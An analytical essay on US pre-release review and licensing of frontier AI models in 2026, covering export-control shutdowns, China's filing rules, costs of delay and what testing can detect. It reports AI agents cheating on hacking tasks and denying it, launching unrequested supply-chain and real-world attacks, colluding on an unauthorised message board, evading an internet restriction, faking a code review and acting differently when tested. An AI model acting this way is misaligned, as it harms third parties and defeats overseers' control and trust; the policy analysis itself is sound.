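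Levi and colleagues mention no time limit for the fourth step, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. But not all of that time is extra delay. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, one of the four risks in Amodei's proposal.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security, a legal journal, explains that Trump could not have created one without either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Still, Levi and colleagues warn that companies that do not take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

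### From voluntary access to permission

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 was the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, and they stayed off until 30 June.

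Export law was poorly suited to this. The Commerce Department can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But people who use a model through Anthropic's website receive only its answers, not its weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department has said that potential access to something that does not exist yet is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

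On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which generally opposes Trump, argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor also describes a shift towards licensing, but it worries mainly that the restrictions will slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

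Calling both cases "licensing" hides a difference in timing. The government withdrew Fable 5 after its release, much as the 1906 drug act let it remove medicines from the market. The handling of GPT-5.6 was closer to approval before release, since the public got the model only after officials had agreed. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it could reasonably have expected an export-control letter of its own if it had refused.

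In early August, officials finalised the framework the order called for, but they did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release.

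Later steps have concerned companies' internal controls, and none requires government approval before a release. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on controls and audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. An executive order of the same day required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, but put no duties on companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors (by the end of 2026) and having minimum internal controls in place (by the end of January 2027).

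### What the interruptions cost

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of either interruption, but revenue gives a rough ceiling on the sales Anthropic lost while its models were off. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. At the second-quarter rate, Anthropic's total revenue over 18 days was about $2.3 billion, or somewhat more because sales were growing. The lost sales were probably a small part of this, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. If customers cut their spending by 5%, for example, Anthropic lost about $115 million.

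The surveys discussed earlier suggest that each new leading model is worth very roughly $6 billion a year to American consumers. On that basis, 18 days without Fable 5 cost them about $300 million, and a 12-day wait for GPT-5.6 cost them about $200 million. The surveys are too noisy to rule out a loss close to zero, and they exclude users abroad. The public could use neither model from 26 to 30 June, so customers of one company could not switch to the other's new model.

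The restrictions on Fable 5 were aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship, including that of foreign employees at American companies. Withdrawing a model also does more damage per day than delaying it, because customers who have started to rely on it have to switch back without knowing for how long. The wait for GPT-5.6 was less disruptive, but it favored the trusted partners, who got the model on the planned date while their competitors had to wait. The partners may have gained some of what their competitors lost.

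It is much harder to find out what either delay achieved. According to Sexton's memo, the government acted against Anthropic after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. Presumably officials and Anthropic examined that report, but neither the Center for American Progress nor Reuters mentions any change to the safeguards before the models came back. The Center's account of GPT-5.6 also mentions no test results or new safeguards. As the example of the flawed model showed, waiting is worthwhile only if it could change the decision or the product. These delays may have done so, and the Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but outsiders have no way to check.

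An earlier review might have been less disruptive. If government testers had received Fable 5 in early May, they might have found the weakness before anyone depended on the model. Thirty days of testing is longer than an 18-day shutdown, but some of it could have overlapped with Anthropic's own preparations.

### Secrecy and political discretion

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models in June. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A comparable OpenAI model stayed on sale during the June restrictions. Officials might have treated the two companies differently to punish one they disliked, or because they had specific evidence against one model and not the other. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell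 which explanation was right.

The Center for American Progress lists further ways to abuse such a system. An administration could name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. It could delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center doesn't claim that any of these hypothetical abuses has happened, but they would be hard to detect under the present arrangement.

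The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which capabilities worry it most. This doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. The government could publish which kinds of models it reviews, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, just as a tax authority can publish the tax code without revealing how it picks returns to audit.

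Published criteria can also go out of date. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but developers can stay just below it, or greatly improve a model after its main training with relatively little computing. An article in Tech Policy Press therefore recommends using any threshold, whether public or classified, only to select models for closer examination. Under its proposal, the examination would include tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training, and an authority would be able to update the criteria. A statute would have to give the agency that discretion.

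The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. If courts treat models or their output as protected speech, the Constitution would probably require a licensing law to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

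A full court hearing, however, might well have taken longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was off, and Anthropic would already have lost the sales by then. A short deadline for officials to produce evidence would protect developers better, particularly if the restriction lapsed when officials missed it. Similarly, under the 1938 drug law, approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the agency could extend that period to at most 180 days. The risk is that an overworked agency lets a dangerous model through by default, or decides in haste, as critics of the later drug deadlines suspect.

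The James Madison Institute opposes any such authority because it believes that whoever is in power will eventually use a regulatory choke point for political ends. It prefers that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. This is a serious objection to a new agency, but the government stopped Fable 5 without creating one. If the law stays as it is, export controls will remain available for the next dispute.

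A statute could also make matters worse by adding a new power over releases without limiting the old ones. An administration that failed to meet the published criteria for blocking a model could then block it under export law instead. The case for a statutory agency is therefore strongest if Congress also makes the agency's procedure the only way to stop a release for safety reasons, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

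### Delays that developers chose

Nolan's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organisations in April 2026. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. By early June, the partners had identified more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Fable 5 came out with new safeguards that passed high-risk requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to an older and less capable model, according to Traders Union, a financial website citing CNBC.

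This is the clearest case in 2026 of people using a delay to make a release safer. The public waited about two months for a model of this class while defenders fixed software and the developer built safeguards. But another company soon reported a way around the safeguards, and defenders have not necessarily fixed every vulnerability they have found.

The financial cost is unknown. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion around the time of the restriction to $47 billion in May, so the restriction did not stop its growth. The company might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, or the publicity about a model too dangerous to release might have attracted customers.

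On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted more time to protect its weights from theft and to work on alignment, getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though some of that work probably preceded the delay and would have happened without it.

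The cost will come when the model is released. The formula for a constant lag gives an upper estimate. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% a quarter and all of that growth depended on new models, a six-week lag would reduce revenue by about 16%, or $2.6 billion a quarter at the July-to-September level. The real loss should be much smaller, since revenue also grows when existing customers find more uses for current models. Anthropic can also use the computers for something else in the meantime. But Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

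Under its 14-day rule, Anthropic will wait two weeks before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. If the new one would make their work 10% faster, they lose a little over a day of work per generation, which adds up slowly. The loss would be much larger if the new model could do research that its predecessor couldn't do at all. The wait gives Anthropic time to notice dangerous behaviour before the model influences its successors, whereas a review of public releases may come too late for that.

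Amodei has long said that caution costs Anthropic money. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that this had "real commercial consequences". In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Nobody can observe how an earlier Claude would have sold, and Anthropic has reason to emphasise what it gave up because it advertises its caution.

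Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for revenue lost in the June shutdown or through delays that Anthropic chose. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses" in connection with the government's measures in February. On the June shutdown, it warned that similar actions could happen again and could seriously harm its reputation.

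Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, possibly the same delay that Amodei announced a month later. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business to investors. The company has legal room to accept such costs because it is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity.

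Voluntary delays are a poor guide to the cost of compulsory ones. A developer can choose to wait when doing so does it little harm, such as when it is short of computing power or well ahead of its rivals, and it can stop waiting when a rival catches up. An authority knows less about the developer's business and may have to apply the same waiting period to everyone. However, a company that waits alone can lose customers to its rivals, and a rule that covers them all reduces that loss.

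### China's filing rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator tests the service and can delay its launch, so filing works much like approval.

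A technical document of February 2024 set out what providers should check. It listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers where accuracy matters especially. A provider needs:

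- a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering;
- at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, many of them about Chinese politics and culture, with a refusal rate of at most 5%.

Under the last requirement, a provider can't pass by having its chatbot refuse all sensitive questions. Providers must also check samples of their training data. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

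The regulator accepted its first group of services at the end of August 2023. Its list had reached 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has grown since. This shows that an authority can process hundreds of AI services, although many of them are specialised products far from the frontier. The list leaves out services that the regulator rejected or companies gave up on, so nobody can use it to calculate a rejection rate. A company that builds a product on a model that has already been filed can usually go through a simpler local registration.

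The regulator doesn't publish waiting times either. Advisers who prepare filings often quote three to six months. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process had taken months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Most of that delay came before the rules took effect, and Baidu was still improving the product, so the delay does not measure how long a review takes.

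Political discretion is a problem in China too. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that trade tensions with the United States had led the regulator to hold up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones. If the report is correct, Apple's customers had to wait because of politics unrelated to the product's safety.

Most of the Chinese review concerns what a chatbot may tell the public. A provider can often fix a failure by blocking a topic, for instance with a keyword filter that leaves the model's abilities unchanged. An authority worried about biological weapons has to find out whether determined experts can get past such filters. It also needs a far stricter standard than 90%, since one detailed answer could cause a disaster. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons,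 but set no pass mark for those dangers.

The benefits are just as hard to compare. When the Chinese regulator keeps a chatbot from discussing a banned subject, it counts that as harm prevented, while many users would count it as a loss. The Chinese rules do not apply to models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad, so a developer can keep building its next model while it waits for approval. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, but attributing that gap to the filing rules would require separating their effect from that of American restrictions on advanced chips.

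## What review can prevent and what it misses

The safety gain from reviewing a model is the harm that would have happened without the review but doesn't happen with it. We can write it as the product of four factors:

expected harm prevented = chance that the model would cause serious harm × chance that the review detects the danger × share of the harm that refusal or repair then prevents × size of the harm

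Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Suppose also that a review would detect the danger half the time, and that refusing or repairing the model would then prevent 40% of the damage. On average, the review would prevent $1 billion of damage. If each of the four numbers could be half or twice as large, that average could be anywhere from about $60 million to $16 billion.

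Detecting a danger counts as a benefit of required approval only if the developer would have missed the danger or released the model anyway. Otherwise the developer's own tests would have prevented the harm without an approval rule.

### How likely a model is to cause serious harm

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, co-wrote a study for Harvard's Belfer Center on how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, defined as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he expects such an attack to use either a model whose weights anyone can download or a poorly safeguarded closed model. He thinks a developer can make its model very secure against consistent misuse if it controls all access and uses every available filter and monitoring system. If he is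 right, a review does the most good when the developer is careless, and the average benefit across all developers will be misleading.

Many industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack on banks, the internet, power or water, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Security professionals are more doubtful. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched". These forecasts also cover AI as a whole, but a reviewer needs to know the chance that one particular model will cause a disaster. If the chance of a disaster this year were 30%, and 15 new models were equally likely to cause it, the chance for each model would be 2%.

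Actual attacks are hard to trace to a model. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. The government had not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Entrepreneur describes an alleged bank theft in South Korea, in which the hacker used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers and Claude Code to find buyers for it. An American approval rule would have covered only Claude Code.

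For biological weapons, the best evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

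That is roughly four people against five. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which fits anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The trial is reassuring about what beginners could do with models from mid-2025, but it can't show how much a trained biologist would gain, and it provides little evidence about a model under review now.

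In an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and AI made little difference to their plans. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the same teams would have found a deadlier plan later, or a use for AI outside their assignment.

### What the British tests can detect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed results on dangerous capabilities. One of its tests consists of 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

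AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without help. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a weakly defended range in two of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has three separately protected areas, and AISI did not plant any route through them. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and must gain administrative control of the research area.

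AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one standard set of Windows protections was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

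Testers seem likely to detect this kind of danger, because a capability that appears in every run is hard to miss. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to stay useful for much longer. Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, so they have to keep building harder ones.

Knowing that a model can hack a network doesn't settle whether to release it, because defenders want the same skill. The decision depends on whether the safeguards will stop attackers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but that count doesn't show how many the testers missed. To estimate that, someone would have to plant known flaws in a model and see how many the testers found.

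AISI can't test a model it doesn't receive, and it has no legal power to demand one. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had declined to share one for the second time in a month. OpenAI evidently did share GPT-6.2 Astra, since it says AISI tested a pre-release version.

### Models that behave differently in a test

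It is harder to test what a model will do when nobody has told it to cause harm. In July, AISI reported that all five frontier models it examined cheated on hacking tasks, and that most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that cheats by finding the answer without doing the work can look more capable than it is. Cheating is also a warning that the model may ignore limits in other settings.

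AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside its assignment. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in outside tests OpenAI described when it launched the model, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without it.

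A model may behave better in a test than in use if clues reveal that it is being tested. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models when they behave as they would in use. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models behave well during the test, it catches only 40% of them, and that chance rises to about 6%. A longer review of the same kind would not help much. Testers need other evidence, such as records of what the model did during training and internal use, when it had fewer clues that it was being examined.

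Developers sometimes hold back a model because of bad test results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI found that problem itself, so an official review would not have helped detect it. A review might have made a difference with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released although outside testers had seen it launch unrequested attacks. OpenAI could reply that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and that the tests were simulations with the filters off. Without a legal standard, each developer decides for itself how bad a test result has to be before it holds a model back.

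### How much harm refusal or repair prevents

Refusing to approve a model prevents little harm if attackers can soon use a similar one. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Suppose a closed model would help criminals do $1 billion of damage a month for two years, and an equally capable open model will appear in six months. Refusing the closed model prevents only the first six months of damage, a quarter of the total. If defenders use those months to fix half of the weaknesses attackers would have exploited, the later damage also falls by half, and the share prevented rises to about 63%. The gain from refusal therefore depends on how people use the extra time. The partners who received Mythos early used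 it to find vulnerabilities, which reduces damage more than waiting does.

Six months could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The Chinese company Zhipu announced that its open model GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for the restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified this result, and Mythos stayed comfortably ahead on another measure, according to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*.

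Fixing a model can be better than refusing to approve it because users still get the model. A developer can add filters, block suspicious accounts or train the model to refuse harmful requests. These measures fail if someone steals the weights, and they can fail without theft, as when someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

A review can also reduce harm by warning people. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks, and a warning before its release would have given organisations more time to act.

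### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company puts the wider losses in the trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses used less AI and investors left the industry. Some people in the insurance business consider such warnings overblown. Amodei has spoken of "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" from a swarm of agents. Neither estimate is based on experience of a similar disaster.

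In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposed borrowing a method that the American government uses for terrorism. A 2002 law, passed after the September 11 attacks, requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover and share very large losses with the government. To find out how large those losses could be, the Treasury runs a yearly exercise called a data call:

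1. A Treasury office writes a detailed scenario that has never happened.
2. Insurers estimate what it would cost them, and how much of the bill would fall on the government. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.
3. An outside contractor combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. The instructions give exact coordinates and the types of building hit. Another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced modelled losses of more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4–7 million a year.

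For AI, one group would write stories of possible disasters and a separate group of underwriters would price them. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the two groups independent, and sets out the mathematics. If disasters occur at an average rate per year, then:

expected yearly loss = disasters per year × average loss per disaster

An analyst who relies only on past disasters will put zero into this formula for anything that has never happened. An analyst who also uses scenarios might enter a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack and a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $1 trillion one, for a combined expected loss of $4 billion a year. Disasters nobody has imagined still count as zero, but repeating the exercise should leave fewer of them. Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriters to temper exaggerated fears, because they have to work out how each scenario would lead to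 losses.

The terrorism exercise estimates what an attack would cost, though, not how likely it is. An AI exercise closely modeled on it would improve estimates of the size of harm but leave the probability as uncertain as before. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate both, but they may be no better than anyone else at guessing the odds of something new, as Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues. There is so little evidence that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance know what it should cost. Insurers' estimates would also leave out losses that no policy covers.

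Insurers' limits on AI cover suggest how little they know about the risks. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of one AI insurer said the billions of dollars of cover that the largest developers want do not exist "on planet Earth". Carpenter and colleagues reply that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that terrorism insurance is now a thriving market. But the government pays most of the largest terrorism losses, so that market doesn't prove that private insurers can price such losses.

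Better records of small incidents could help underwriters estimate how often safeguards fail, though not how bad the worst failure would be. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system people in aviation use to report safety problems.

### Harm before release

A review at public release would have come too late to prevent the best-known incident of 2026. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The research organisation METR, which investigated, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the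 test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. An authority waiting for a finished model would have had nothing to decide. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during training, which is an even earlier stage than testing.

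Official testers can cause the same problem. In its account of the incident, AISI reports that it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in total, and found 19 cases in which Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped, and it had switched off the developers' hacking filters. The programmer Simon Willison therefore finds it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. In one case, an agent submitted a change containing hidden instructions to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. Any harm that official tests cause must be subtracted from the safety gain from review.

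A developer may use a model internally for months between testing and release. Outsiders can't misuse the model during that time unless they steal it. But the model can still take harmful actions on its own, as the agents did in July, and it can help build its successor. Approval at release therefore mainly addresses misuse by customers, and a developer could comply fully while running a more dangerous model inside the company.

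Regulators could add earlier checks:

- Before a large training run, they could check that the developer can protect the weights from thieves.
- Before tests of hacking or similar skills, they could check that the test system has no open route to the internet and that someone is watching it.
- Before internal deployment, they could ask for evidence that the model stays within its instructions.

The FDA's power to stop human trials is a comparable early check. Sexton wants evaluation to continue throughout development and notes that the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply to models still in development.

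Some checks are much more burdensome than others. Isolating a test network takes engineers and equipment but need not delay anyone. A waiting period before internal use, such as the one Amodei proposes, is a greater burden because it holds up work on the next model. It makes sense to start with the less burdensome measures. Inspectors would also need to act quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so inspectors visiting once a quarter would have discovered it long afterwards. An automatic alarm triggered when agents contact an outside system might have stopped it on the first day.

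### Would China overtake?

Critics such as Castro argue that an American approval requirement would hold back American companies while foreign ones carried on. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, is less gloomy. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models.

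The larger figure is based on computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Judging by how past models improved with more computing, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China makes up about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following somewhat higher, because a follower can also copy proven techniques and buy training material once it is cheaper.

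If American developers keep building but release their models later, Chinese developers also have to wait for the newest models to learn from. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay that costs Chinese developers roughly six months of fresh material, so the balance hardly changes. The result depends on how much of the American delay passes through to China. Take a starting gap of seven months, and suppose American companies currently release models as soon as they are ready. After a three-month review requirement has been in force for some time, the American lead would be:

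| Extra delay to Chinese models | Lead of the best public American model | Lead of the best unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.5 months | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Customers and ordinary businesses can use only public models, so delaying a release shrinks their lead over China unless it delays Chinese developers by the same amount. The lead stays the same or grows for an intelligence agency with early access or a developer building its next model. It can grow to only about 13 or 14 months, which is how far behind Chinese developers would be if they worked entirely alone.

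This argument applies only to release delays. A rule that slowed American development would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts the lead would disappear. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, also think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown.

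Nobody has a good estimate of that share. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what Chinese companies had used Anthropic's models for, and judged the effect very mixed. Most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up data, which several models could handle. Knowledge also spreads without public access to a model. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and once one company has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. An American review would not stop that kind of learning, so such learning belongs nearer to the top row of the table.

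American companies are also cutting off distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data Chinese developers collect by 90–99%, though it expects the developers to find ways around them. The defences might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If they keep working, China will fall further behind even without release delays. A delay would also deprive Chinese developers of less, because they would be learning less from each new model.

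Estimates of the starting gap between American and Chinese models also vary. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while a Stanford report suggested that Chinese models had largely caught up in quality (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). According to ChinaTalk, the true lead is probably about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies keep their best models in-house.

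Other American policies make the effect of a review still harder to isolate. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next major model is late, and that Moonshot, another leading developer, might take more than a year between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. If the United States introduced approval now and China fell further behind, the chip rules might be the only cause.

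China may also delay its own models. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators handled the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, but he thinks the same officials could apply it to models' hacking skills if they came to see those as a threat.

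Even a comfortable lead over China may not persuade politicians to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down could not tell her how large it had to be. She thinks their fear of China rests partly on misleading evidence, so a few more months of lead would not remove it.

The safety benefit of American review also depends on whether Chinese open models improve by learning from American releases. If they do, a review delays the day when anyone can download a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, the six-month wait for an equally capable open model might become seven or eight months, so refusing approval would prevent a larger share of the harm. If Chinese developers make the same progress on their own, American review would not add this delay.

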